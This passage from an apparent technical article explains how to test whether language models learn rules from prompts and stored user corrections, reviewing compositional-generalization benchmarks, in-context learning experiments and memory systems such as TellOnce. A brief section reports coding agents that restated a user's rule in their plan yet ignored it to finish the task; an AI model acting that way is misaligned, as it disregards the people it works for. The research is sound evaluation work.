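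They replaced the 21 controlled words with invented ones such as "bahufowu", after checking that none of the invented words occurred in T5's pretraining text. The score fell to between 64% and 69%. It fell to between 6% and 32% when they used completely new symbols, which T5 had no way to relate to letters or words. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports a similar experiment, in which replacing words lowered the accuracy of pretrained models but not of other models.

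A control in the same study weakens the conclusion for invented words. Kim and colleagues also tested each new word in the position where the model had already seen it, which requires no new combination. With invented words, T5 got 70% to 78% of these sentences right, and 74% to 80% when the word was in a new position. So T5 had trouble with invented words, but moving them to a new position didn't make them harder. Only the new symbols produced a clear gap, with 38% to 79% right in the familiar position and 7% to 37% in the new one. Orhan's results suggest that exposure to the test words isn't the full explanation, because a model pretrained only to translate German into French also scored 83% on COGS.

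The required form of the answer can also distort a score. COGS counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly, and *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of these formulas that strongly affect performance. A date test has the same problem if the scoring program accepts only "7 August 2026", because a model that writes "7th August 2026" has also put the month in words and should get credit for that.

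Some tasks may be hard because the right answer doesn't follow from the training data. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) examined an easy COGS task and one on which models make no progress. They argue that the training data leave the hard task's target ambiguous or even contradict it. They also think pretraining can resolve the ambiguity without invalidating the test, so prior knowledge isn't always contamination. The date correction also depends on such knowledge.

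Different tests of compositional generalization rank the same models differently. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* compares six approaches on 18 splits from four datasets. Two splits were more likely to rank the approaches similarly if their data came from the same source than if they used the same definition of compositionality. The rankings may differ partly because "compositional" covers several abilities. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) separates five, including handling longer inputs, coping with synonyms, and choosing between a rule and its exceptions.

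### Meta-learning and recent models

Lake and Baroni suggested in 2017 that a network might learn to generalize by practicing on many small tasks with similar rules. In 2023 they tried this with meta-learning for compositionality. Word meanings changed from one practice task to the next, so the network couldn't rely on memorizing them and had to work them out from a few examples in its input. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, credit meta-learning methods, including this one, with scores above 70% on hard SCAN and COGS splits.

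Standard networks can therefore learn to combine parts if their training rewards it. A developer could train an assistant in a similar way on many people's corrections. A fair test would then need kinds of corrections that weren't in that training, because otherwise a good score might reflect pairs of rules the assistant had already seen.

Small models without such practice still struggle. Katrapati and Shrivastava replaced recurring phrases in SCAN with templates such as "_ around _ twice", then trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch. It scored only 48% on the "jump" split.

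Larger pretrained models struggled with *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025), which tests whether a model that can answer simple questions can also answer questions built from them. One example asks for the spouse of Marian Shields Robinson's child who is also the parent of Malia Obama. The model must write a query for DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on questions that contained up to 75%, 50% or 25% of the links in the full question. Its F1 scores on the larger test questions were 0.45, 0.26 and 0.09, respectively. In other runs, no model scored above 0.57, even though the prompt contained solved smaller questions that together supplied every part of the answer.

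Low scores like these could mean that a model doesn't know the parts. With examples in the prompt, the best model on the hardest dataset scored only 0.51 on questions with a single link. Schmidt and colleagues therefore calculated a second score that accounts for whether the model knows the parts. It counts a correct answer as a success only if the model also correctly answered every smaller question within the larger one, and it counts a wrong answer as a failure to combine only if the model correctly answered smaller questions that together cover the whole. This score also never exceeded 0.57 on the test questions, so not knowing the parts can't explain all the errors.

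GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, the strongest models in that study, are far behind current assistants, and database queries are much harder to write than dates. So the results don't show that a current assistant would fail to combine two format corrections, but the second score would work equally well for testing whether it can.

Peng, Uselis and colleagues asked in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* whether benchmark scores are rising because models have gained new abilities or because the tested combinations are familiar. They tested CLIP models, which match images with text, on combinations that were included, partly included or not included in training. Accuracy fell from each group to the next. When a user has made several corrections, a tester can make the same comparison by computing one score for pairs that the user has already corrected together and another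 for new pairs.

### Testing two corrections together

The user corrects the payment reminder's date in one sentence and its amount in another. Both corrections stay in place while the model handles later inputs.

| Input | Correct output | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Your bill for 40 euros is due on 07/08/2026" | "Your bill for 40 euros is due on 7 August 2026" | date |
| "Your bill for EUR 40 is due on 7 August 2026" | "Your bill for 40 euros is due on 7 August 2026" | amount |
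| "Your bill for EUR 40 is due on 07/08/2026" | "Your bill for 40 euros is due on 7 August 2026" | both |
| "To pay EUR 40, use `form_07-08-2026.pdf`" | "To pay 40 euros, use `form_07-08-2026.pdf`" | amount only |
| `amount: EUR 40, due: 07/08/2026` | unchanged | neither |

The first three inputs have almost the same length and wording, so sentence length can't explain a lower score on the third. COGS has no cases like the last two. In the fourth, the model has to apply one correction but not the other, and a model that always applies them together will rename the file.

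The first two inputs show how well the model makes each change on its own. Suppose it gets 90% of the dates and 80% of the amounts right across many such sentences. If needing both changes in one sentence made neither harder, the model would get the date wrong in 10% of sentences and the amount wrong in 20%. At most 30% of the sentences would then contain an error, so at least 70% would be entirely right. If the model gets only 50% right, at least 20 percentage points of the loss come from having to make both changes. With small samples, part of the gap could be chance.

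The tester should also record which change is missing. If the model usually drops the first correction, it may be giving priority to the latest one, and reversing the order would show this. If it drops the amount correction in either order, that correction is probably weaker. Running the first input without the amount correction would also show whether adding a second correction interferes with the first.

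The date and amount corrections change different words, so these sentences resemble the lexical cases in COGS. A harder test uses corrections that affect the same words. Suppose the user also changed "The office opened on 12 May 2026" to "The office opened on 12 May" and commented "Leave out the current year". The deadline "07/08/2026" should then become "7 August". The model has to apply one correction to the result of the other, which it has never had to do before.

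Some combinations have no clear answer. If the user has shortened "Department" to "Dept." in table headings, a September date in a heading could become "7 September 2026" or "7 Sept. 2026". The user's corrections don't settle which is right, so only the user can decide.

Current assistants were trained on many reminders with dates and amounts in the user's preferred style, so they may get the combined sentence right without relying on the corrections. An invented word avoids this. If the user changes "customers" to "fennors" in a newsletter, no model will write "fennors" without that correction. "Customers must pay by 07/08/2026" should then become "Fennors must pay by 7 August 2026". As in the study with "bahufowu", the test also needs sentences that require only the new word, because the model may fail on the word itself. An ordinary-looking word is better than a random symbol. However,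 the model has no prior knowledge of where a rule about an invented word applies, so the user has to state the rule's scope.

One pair of corrections is not enough, because scores varied so much between equally difficult splits of CFQ. The tester can use several pairs, correct different example sentences for each, and run every version more than once. If a developer trains the corrections into the weights, these runs should use different random seeds. The developer also needs two separate groups of combined sentences, one for deciding when to stop training and one for the final score.

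## What can mislead a test of learning from the prompt

Suppose that after the meeting correction, a model writes invoice dates in words and leaves data fields unchanged. This is what the user wanted, but the model may not have learned the rule from the correction. It may have already learned the convention, in which case the correction only indicated that this user cares about it. Or it may have written the invoice date in words only because the invoice sentence resembles the meeting sentence.

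A model may format dates correctly because it learned the rule from the prompt or because it already knew the convention. The difference doesn't matter to a user who only wants tidy dates, but it does to a tester who uses the result to predict how the model will handle other corrections. A model that relies on familiar conventions will do well with date formats and badly with a rule that only one office uses.

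### Recognizing a task instead of learning it

Most research on this problem uses classification tasks. The prompt contains a few examples, such as movie reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review for the model to label. If the model labels it correctly, the examples may have taught it to tell positive reviews from negative ones, or they may only have shown it that the task is to judge reviews, which it could already do.

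In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the examples in a prompt need correct labels. They assigned labels at random, so an enthusiastic review might be labeled "negative". They used six models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Models generally scored much higher with correctly labeled examples than with no examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points.

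Other changes lowered scores more. Most setups lost 3 to 16 points when the researchers replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that predicted the label from the text lost 5 to 16 points. So the examples helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named the two explanations in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, the model identifies a task it already knows and applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it learns a new connection between inputs and labels from the examples. The researchers compared three kinds of prompt on 16 datasets.

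| Labels in the prompt | What can help the model |
|---|---|
| The usual words, correctly assigned | recognition and learning |
| The usual words, assigned at random | recognition |
| Numbers such as 0 and 1, consistently assigned, with no description of the task | learning |

For the last kind, they drew a new assignment of numbers for every prompt, because models tended to associate 0 with "negative".

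Scores with random labels hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about ten points above chance after eight randomly labeled examples. When numbers replaced the usual labels, scores rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well with numbers as with the usual labels.

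Using numbers as labels doesn't completely rule out recognition. A model given movie reviews labeled 0 and 1 may detect that they differ in sentiment, and then it only has to infer which number means "positive". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition.

A stricter control is to reverse all the labels, so that the examples contradict what the model already knows. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) describes this experiment, with 16 examples for each of two labels. The researchers scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would get 0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it mostly followed the reversed examples. Small models hardly changed their answers.

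The same study compared Google's PaLM models with instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. The tuned versions were better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed ones. With all labels in the prompt reversed, an untuned model's accuracy, scored against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, while the tuned models never fell clearly below 50%. The assistants that users correct have had this kind of training, so they may learn a correction less readily when it contradicts a convention than when it adds something new.

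Later experiments gave different results. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) repeated the random-label test on seven newer models with only about a billion weights each. On tasks such as sentiment analysis, the share of correct labels considerably affected performance, contrary to Min and colleagues' findings. When the researchers reversed the labels and counted the reversed answers as correct, all seven models did better with examples than without. That baseline is easy to beat, because a model without examples will usually give the ordinary answer, which this test counts as wrong. Still, small models no longer seem limited to recognition.

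Recognition and learning also depend on partly separate components inside a model. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier parts of the text. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) scored every head in models with 3 to 34 billion weights on how far it pushed the model toward the possible labels as a group, and on how far it favored the correct label over the others.

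They then switched off the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama3-8B. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were any of the possible labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10 points, but accuracy fell by about 30 points. The researchers also scrambled the letters of the example texts so that there was nothing left to learn from them. Switching off the learning heads then made almost no difference, as one would expect if those heads connect texts with labels.

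The random-label control also works for corrections, if there are several. Suppose a user has rewritten six dates in prose as words and left six dates in data fields alone. The tester makes a second version of the history in which six of the twelve dates, chosen at random, are in words. If the model's handling of dates in new sentences and new data fields is the same after the second history as after the first, it is relying on convention rather than on the user's corrections.

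A single correction can't be shuffled, but the tester can replace the familiar format with an arbitrary one, for example by having the user change "03/04/2026" to "3=April=2026". No style guide recommends this format, so the model can't know it in advance, although it may use its general knowledge to guess that data fields are exempt from the rule.

### Copying from the most similar example

A model can also do well by finding the most similar earlier text and continuing in the same way. Researchers trace part of this ability to induction heads, which are attention heads that copy. If a prompt mentions "Dr. Okafor" and later contains "Dr." again, an induction head attends to what followed the earlier "Dr." and makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word. In a prompt with labeled reviews, the colon in the last "Sentiment:" matches the earlier colons, so the head makes the labels that followed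 them more likely.

A model can copy a pattern from the prompt without finding an exact match. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of induction heads that described a looser version, in which the model finds something similar and continues by analogy. After "The meeting is on 3 April 2026", a model could complete "The concert is on" with a date in the same format, without having learned a rule for writing dates in prose.

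Yang and colleagues found that induction heads have more to do with recognition than with learning. On average, the strongest tenth of induction heads ranked at about the top 20% of all heads for recognition but only around the middle for learning. In their classification tasks, copying apparently helped the models identify the possible labels, and other heads did more to pick the right one.

To detect copying in a correction test, the tester can write a simple program that treats each new input like the most similar example in the prompt. The useful test cases are those that this nearest-neighbor program gets wrong. Suppose the prompt shows that the user changed "The meeting is on 03/04/2026" and left `invoice_due_date: 07/09/2026` alone. If the program counts shared words, it makes two mistakes here:

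| New input | Most similar example | What the program does | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The invoice due date is 05/11/2026" | the data field | leaves the digits | words |
| `the_meeting_is_on: 05/11/2026` | the meeting sentence | writes words | digits |

A model that gets both right isn't copying based on shared words. It could still be relying on another kind of similarity, such as the underscores, so it helps to run the program with more than one measure of similarity. The partial exposure test described earlier checks more generally whether overall resemblance affects the answers.

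#### Between memorizing and following an algorithm

Niu and colleagues studied copying by itself, using prompts that no model could have memorized. In one task, the prompt contained ten random words or word fragments, a target, ten other random items, and then the first ten again. The model had to produce the target. Every model in the open Pythia family with at least 410 million weights did so in more than 98% of cases.

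But the copying was not completely general. At every size, the models did worse when the sequences consisted of items that are rarer in ordinary text. They also did worse when other items interrupted the repeated sequence. With ten different filler items inside each occurrence, the largest Pythia model's score fell from 99.9% to 70.7%.

Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither mere memorization nor a symbolic algorithm, by which they mean a procedure that works the same way whatever the symbols are. The evidence is strong against memorization but weaker against an algorithm, because a model might have an exact procedure for copying and still confuse rare items with one another after seeing so little of them in training. They also estimated how common an item was from its place in the model's vocabulary list, which is only a rough guide.

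In a correction test, if the in-scope cases contain common words and the look-alikes contain rare product codes, the model may handle them differently for reasons unrelated to the rule. The tester should use the same names and words in both.

### Order, recency and the most common answer

The order of the examples can affect the answer even when their content stays the same. A model may favor the answer in the latest example (a recency effect) or the most common answer in the prompt (a majority-label effect). Suppose a user has corrected three dates in prose, so every date in the prompt is now in words, and the model has seen no data fields. If the model then writes dates in words everywhere, even in data fields, it may have learned too broad a rule, or it may just be following the majority.

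Niu and colleagues provide some evidence that position matters. In one of their tasks, each example showed a sequence of random words and then repeated the word at a fixed position, such as the second. The model had to do the same with a new sequence. With four-word sequences, the largest Pythia model was right 78% of the time when the rule was to repeat the first word, 22% for the second, 30% for the third and 90% for the last. The four rules are equally easy to state, but a tester who tried only the last would have concluded that the model learned such rules well. These results concern the position of words within an example, so they don't show how much the order of corrections would matter.

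Models may also pick up how common each answer is. Min and colleagues found that random labels did even less harm when they matched the label frequencies in the real data than when every label was equally common. A model can use these frequencies without connecting any particular text with its label.

A tester can control for the balance and order of examples by showing equal numbers of changed and unchanged dates and varying their order between runs. Suppose the model writes new invoice dates in words 90% of the time when the last example is a corrected sentence, and 60% of the time when it is an untouched data field (these numbers are invented). The tester should report both the 75% average and the 30-point difference, because a user whose last example is a data field will get the worse result.

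If there is only one correction, the tester can vary how much other text comes between it and the test case. A model that follows the correction in the next message but not twenty messages later may have been copying from recent text, or it may have learned the rule and then stopped applying it. The tester can check whether a short reminder such as "Remember my correction" restores the behavior.

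### Answers and rules that were in the training data

The model may have seen the held-out cases in training, even if they are kept apart from the corrected examples. Capano and Böhler (2026) developed a control for this in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, using a model that predicts a missing value in a table from other rows in its context. For each test row, they filled the context with copies of that row, one for every possible answer. This context gives no reason to prefer any answer. If the model still favors the right one, and more strongly than it did before its latest training, it has probably memorized that row.

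The researchers trained the model on the same rows up to 500 times to make memorization likely. They found moderate signs of it in eight of ten tasks. At most, a randomly chosen training row looked more memorized than a new row 67% of the time (chance would be 50%). When they trained on several tasks together and drew rows at random, as developers normally would, only one task showed a detectable signal. These results come from one model for tables and are weak evidence about memorization in language models, but the method is easy to reuse.

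For dates, the tester can show the model the meeting sentence twice, once with "03/04/2026" and once with "3 April 2026", and say that the user accepts both. If the model then writes invoice dates in words, it already tended to do so. This test complements the uncorrected baseline, in which the prompt doesn't draw attention to dates. A model might format dates more carefully after any mention of them, and comparing the real correction with this neutral one removes that effect. Capano and Böhler also averaged their results over 48 versions of the context, some with the rows in different positions or with extra copies of certain answers, which reduces order effects.

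New test cases can't show that a model learned a rule from the prompt if it had already learned the rule in training. For example, style guides have long recommended writing out the month, so a model could apply that rule to a new sentence about an invoice without learning it from the prompt. A published test has a similar weakness because developers can train a model on the rules behind its questions, even if the test's software generates new questions for every run.

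### Rules that contradict what the model knows

The best way to keep prior knowledge from misleading the test is to use a rule that makes that knowledge useless. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) does this by applying one of nine altered arithmetic rules to calculations from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The calculations are deliberately familiar, so a model that recalls the usual result will normally be wrong. The table shows the result of 123 + 10, ordinarily 133, under altered rules.

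| Altered rule | Answer | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to every result | 138 | 133 + 5 |
| Make every result negative | −133 | the opposite of 133 |
| Reverse the digits of all numbers, including the result | 223 | 321 + 1 = 322, reversed |
| Write the result in base 8 | 205 | 2 × 64 + 5 = 133 |

In one version of the test, the model sees only solved examples and must infer the rule. In the other, the prompt also includes the rule in words. Each test set has 405 problems, and a random seed determines both the calculations and details such as the number to add. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five test sets.

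| Model | No examples, no rule | 8 examples | 512 examples | Rule only | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 | 61.4 | 65.2 | 83.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 47.2 | 71.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.8 | 51.1 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 38.7 | 63.5 | 72.2 |

The models scored almost 20% without examples or a rule, even though they had no way of knowing what had changed, because the altered and ordinary answers happen to agree in about a fifth of the problems. If the rule is to shift the digits of every number by two places, for example, 52 remains 52. Similarly, if a user wants the month before the day, "05/05/2026" reads the same in either order. A tester should leave such cases out or report them separately.

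A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a model ignored a new rule or misapplied it. O'Brien and colleagues also sorted Qwen2.5 72B's wrong answers into reversion errors, which would be right in ordinary arithmetic, and novel errors, which are wrong under both the old and the new rule. As the number of examples grew, reversion errors mostly became rarer and novel errors more common, so the model was increasingly applying a new rule incorrectly. But when the rule was to swap two digits or reverse the digits, it still often reverted to ordinary arithmetic after 512 examples.

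#### When an unusual rule is simply harder

The main objection to such tests is that unusual rules are also harder to carry out. Reversing the digits of two numbers, adding them and reversing the result takes more steps than ordinary addition. Even people who understood the rule would make more mistakes. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model was relying on memorized arithmetic.

The version with the stated rule addresses much of this objection, because the model still has to carry out the same steps but doesn't have to infer them. Qwen2.5 72B got 81.8% right with the rule and 512 examples, and 51.1% with the examples alone. So about 18% of its answers were wrong even when it was given the rule, and having to infer the rule lowered its accuracy by another 31 points. For GPT-5, the drop was only 9 points. The strongest model in the study could usually work out a rule that contradicted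 its training, and developers have released stronger models since.

The comparison is imperfect. When the prompt stated the rule about shifting digits, Qwen2.5 72B did worse than with examples alone. That rule often leaves the ordinary answer unchanged, so the model had apparently been getting points by giving the ordinary answer, and the hint may have led it to change answers that should have stayed the same. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that more than one rule may fit even a long list of examples, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable. Finally, both versions of the prompt began by saying that mathematical notation had changed, a warning that a user who edits one date doesn't give.

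If a model scores low when the prompt states the rule, a few very easy cases can help explain why. Suppose the rule is to add 5 to every result. If the model answers 2 to "1 + 1", it hasn't understood or accepted the rule. If it answers 7 but fails on long multiplications, it is probably making mistakes in the calculations.

#### Training models on altered rules

A comparison of two versions of Qwen2.5 7B suggests that more training in ordinary mathematics can make a model more likely to stick to it despite the examples in the prompt. With 64 examples, the general version scored 34.7% and the version specialized in mathematics scored 20.4%, barely more than it would have scored by ignoring the examples.

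O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the general model to infer rules by fine-tuning it on 2,500 prompts for each altered rule, each with eight examples. Accuracy on the training problems rose by as much as 60.6 points. On new problems with the same rules, accuracy rose by 55.1 points for making results negative, but most other gains were much smaller, and accuracy fell by 21.4 points for swapping digits.

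The researchers repeated the experiment, leaving one rule out of the training each time. If the model had learned how to infer rules in general, it should have improved on the missing one. It improved by 31.3 points when the missing rule was to make results negative, but by only 0.4 points on another rule, and it got 25.5 points worse when the missing rule was to swap digits. When the researchers trained it on a single rule, it got worse at all the others.

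So a model can do very well on the altered problems it has practiced without getting any better at learning an altered rule. But this result comes from one small model, and all its training data came from a single random seed, so the data may have been less varied than its quantity suggests. Meta-learning succeeded on SCAN and COGS, which suggests that more varied practice might have worked better.

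#### Reversing the date rule

For dates, the tester can have the user reverse the usual convention. The user changes "The meeting is on 3 April 2026" to "The meeting is on 03/04/2026", changes `due_date: 07/09/2026` to `due_date: 7 September 2026`, and adds the comment "This is deliberate". The model should then write all-digit dates in new sentences and spell out the month in new data fields. A model that follows the usual convention will get both wrong.

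Without the comment, a sensible assistant might take the second edit for a mistake. The comment doesn't reveal how far the rule extends. The tester then runs the same cases with the rule stated in full. If the model gets 85% right with the stated rule and 40% with the edits alone (again, invented numbers), the 45-point difference comes from having to infer the rule. If it gets 40% both times, the model is reluctant or unable to follow this rule, so the test can't show whether it learns from corrections.

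### New rules in long documents

Stating a rule in full is enough when the rule fits in a sentence, but many real rules take pages. In CL-bench, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 500 long texts that contain everything needed for 1,899 tasks. To make the content new to models, experts invented some of it (such as the legal system of a fictional country), altered existing facts and rules, or chose material so specialized that models were unlikely to know it. The researchers checked that the content was new by removing the texts, and a model then solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. The same check is worth using in any test of supposedly new rules.

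In the results published in February 2026, GPT-5.1 scored highest at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. The average for ten models was 17.2%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released more capable models since then, so these figures are a baseline rather than a measure of what models can do now. On *CLBench-V*, a related test that includes images, the best of six models scored 0.28.

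The scores also probably understate how well the models learned. Tasks have about 17 criteria on average, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only 0.92<sup>17</sup> ≈ 24% of the tasks. Some criteria concern format, and 33% to 46% of the failed answers, depending on the model, contained format errors. A correction test would have the same problem if it counted only perfect newsletters, so it should score the dates separately from everything else.

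In one of the four categories, the model has to discover rules from data or explore a simulated environment, while in the others it mostly applies rules stated in the text. The average score in that category was about 12%, roughly 6 points lower than in the rest. Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that inferring rules is harder than applying them. The arithmetic results agree, but this comparison is much less controlled, since the texts in that category were also the longest and scores generally fell with length. The altered arithmetic is better evidence because it uses the same problems with and without the rule stated.

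### Which control to use

The table lists the controls for a date correction. The last row concerns a misleading failure, and the others concern misleading successes.

| What may have happened | Control | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognized a familiar convention | Shuffle which dates the user changed, or use an arbitrary format | Shuffling makes no difference, or the model ignores the arbitrary format |
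| It copied the most similar example | Use cases whose most similar example has the wrong format | The model fails mainly on these cases |
| It followed the latest or most common format | Vary the order and show equal numbers of changed and unchanged dates | The answers change with the order or the numbers |
| It already preferred the right answer, perhaps from training | Show both formats and say that the user accepts either | The model still chooses the format the rule requires |
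| It knew the rule from training | Reverse the rule | The model returns to the usual practice |
| It inferred an unusual rule but couldn't carry it out | State the rule in full | The score stays low |

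## Corrections kept in an assistant's memory

Suppose a user corrects the format of the meeting date on Monday and asks for a newsletter in a new conversation on Thursday. In a typical memory system, a language model reads Monday's conversation and writes a short note, such as "The user wants the month in words". The software stores the note with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning. On Thursday, the software computes an embedding of the newsletter request, looks for notes with similar embeddings and adds them to the prompt. Simpler systems keep all notes in one file and add the whole file to every prompt.

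The correction can go wrong at four stages:

| Stage | A possible failure with the date correction |
|---|---|
| Extracting the rule | The note records when the meeting is instead of how to write dates |
| Storing its scope | The note doesn't mention that data fields keep their digits |
| Retrieving it | The newsletter request doesn't mention dates, so the search finds other notes |
| Acting on it | The note is in the prompt, but the model writes digits anyway |

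The final output rarely shows which stage failed. Digits in the newsletter could come from a bad note, a failed search or a model that didn't follow the note, and each needs a different fix.

### Learning preferences from edits

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework that learns from edits without comments. In the paper's method, CIPHER, a language model compares the assistant's text with the user's edited version and describes a preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points". The software stores this description with an embedding of the document. For a new document, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier documents, and the model merges them into one instruction.

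In the experiment, GPT-4 wrote summaries and emails and also played the user. The simulated user wanted a different style for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and questions and answers for movie reviews. The assistant wasn't told the types. Gao and colleagues measured each edit by how many tokens (words or parts of words) the user had to insert, delete or replace. Over 200 documents, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the total from 48,269 to 32,974 for summaries and from 31,103 to 8,391 for emails. When the assistant was given the user's true preferences, the totals were 6,573 and 1,851.

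Two other methods inferred a single preference for all documents. For summaries, they raised the total to 57,915 and 65,218, both higher than with no learning. Applying a preference too broadly can therefore be worse for a user than ignoring every correction.

PRELUDE doesn't separate learning from testing, because every document produces a score and then another edit to learn from. The total score therefore doesn't measure how well the assistant would do if the user stopped correcting it. The human evidence was also limited to three people, who edited a small sample of summaries according to preferences the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those from the assistant that knew the preferences.

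### Freezing the memory before the test

To measure what an assistant has retained, the tester can separate the two phases:

1. The assistant starts with an empty memory and works on a set of learning tasks, in which the user corrects it.
2. The tester freezes the memory, so that the assistant can read it but not change it.
3. The assistant works on new tasks that neither restate the rule nor bring new corrections. If it asks which date format to use, it gets no answer.
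4. The same assistant does the same tasks with an empty memory, which gives the uncorrected baseline.

Zhou and colleagues used this protocol for TellOnce, their system for storing corrections as rules. They assigned each task entirely to learning or to testing, because a later step of a task can contain text that the user corrected earlier. Pu and colleagues also froze CounterMem's store before testing it.

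Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, started every test from a saved copy of the memory and discarded any changes afterwards. Without this reset, an assistant in a date test could write "7 September 2026" in a newsletter and save that as another example, which may make it more likely to change the next data field.

### Having a rule and following it

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether agents follow corrections that are available to them. In 32 long transcripts from one person who had worked with coding agents for about two months, they found 142 records in which a correction could be matched to behavior that violated it. One correction, for example, was that the agent should clean up its debug files before stopping.

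The researchers chose 19 test tasks from these records. Each task had to involve a recurring preference and make sense without the original conversation, and the researchers excluded near-duplicates. They removed the preference from each task and wrote 29 checks of the agent's final reply or files. The other 123 records supplied the memories. The table shows the average share of checks that six models passed.

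| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five notes retrieved by Mem0, a common memory system | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with their scope and criteria, checked during the task | 70.1% |

The agents failed 45% of the checks even when all the rules were in the prompt, so retrieval couldn't have been the cause. Leaving out the irrelevant rules didn't help, so a cluttered prompt is a poor explanation. Some agents repeated the right rule in their plan but didn't follow it, while others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Zhou and colleagues call the difference between having a rule and following it the access–compliance gap.

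The researchers wrote the 29 rules by hand, while Mem0 had to write its own notes, so retrieval alone doesn't explain Mem0's lower score. The percentages are based on one person's preferences and only 19 tasks. The checks covered only preferences that applied, so an agent that followed every rule everywhere would not have scored lower for it.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, found a similar gap with 1,000 preferences and 16 systems. They asked each system about a preference directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?") and also gave it a task where the preference mattered, such as planning a spring picnic. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the best at using what it remembered, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. The gap may be somewhat overstated, because an answer passed only if it reflected the preference better than one written without any memory.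 A suitable answer could therefore fail if the one written without memory was equally suitable.

### Checks during the task

TellOnce turns rules into automatic checks. Simple rules without exceptions, such as a word limit, can become short programs. A date rule with exceptions would need a language model as the checker. Before using a check, TellOnce generates three to nine sample cases, including some where the rule doesn't apply, and the check must judge all of them correctly. During later tasks, the software checks the agent's planned actions, files and draft replies. If it finds a violation, it can block the action or request a revision, up to three times per user message.

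In the frozen-memory test, three simulated users with different preferences taught the agents on 8 ClawArena scenarios and 30 MemoryArena travel-planning tasks. In ClawArena, agents work with files that change as they work. The agents were then tested on 16 other scenarios and 60 other travel tasks. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference. PGMem is a memory system that links its notes in a graph.

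| Tasks and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
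| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in all six comparisons, and its agents completed their tasks about as well as agents using the other methods. But its score covers both the model and the software that checks the model's drafts. If an agent writes a newsletter with dates in digits, the software can flag the broken date rule and the agent can fix the draft before the user sees it. The user then gets a correct newsletter even though the model didn't apply the rule on its first try.

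The column with rules as text is a closer measure of what the model does with a stored correction, though the result still depends on software to write and select the rules. Adding checks cut violations by another 15 to 16 points on ClawArena but by at most 2.7 points on the travel tasks, where well-chosen rules accounted for nearly all of the reduction. To measure the model itself, a tester should switch the checks off rather than score the draft before the last repair, because earlier checks may already have influenced that draft.

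GPT-6 Luna both ran the checks that needed a language model and scored the final answers. The scoring was blind to which method had produced each answer, but a reply that had passed a check by GPT-6 Luna was probably more likely to score well with the same model, so the benefit of checking may be smaller than it looks.

The test also provides little evidence about over-application. Agents without memory violated a preference in almost every ClawArena round, so few rounds had no applicable preference. The violation rate also does not separately count rules followed in the wrong place. A date test should therefore include data fields and file names among the tasks after the freeze.

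### Notes that change the rule

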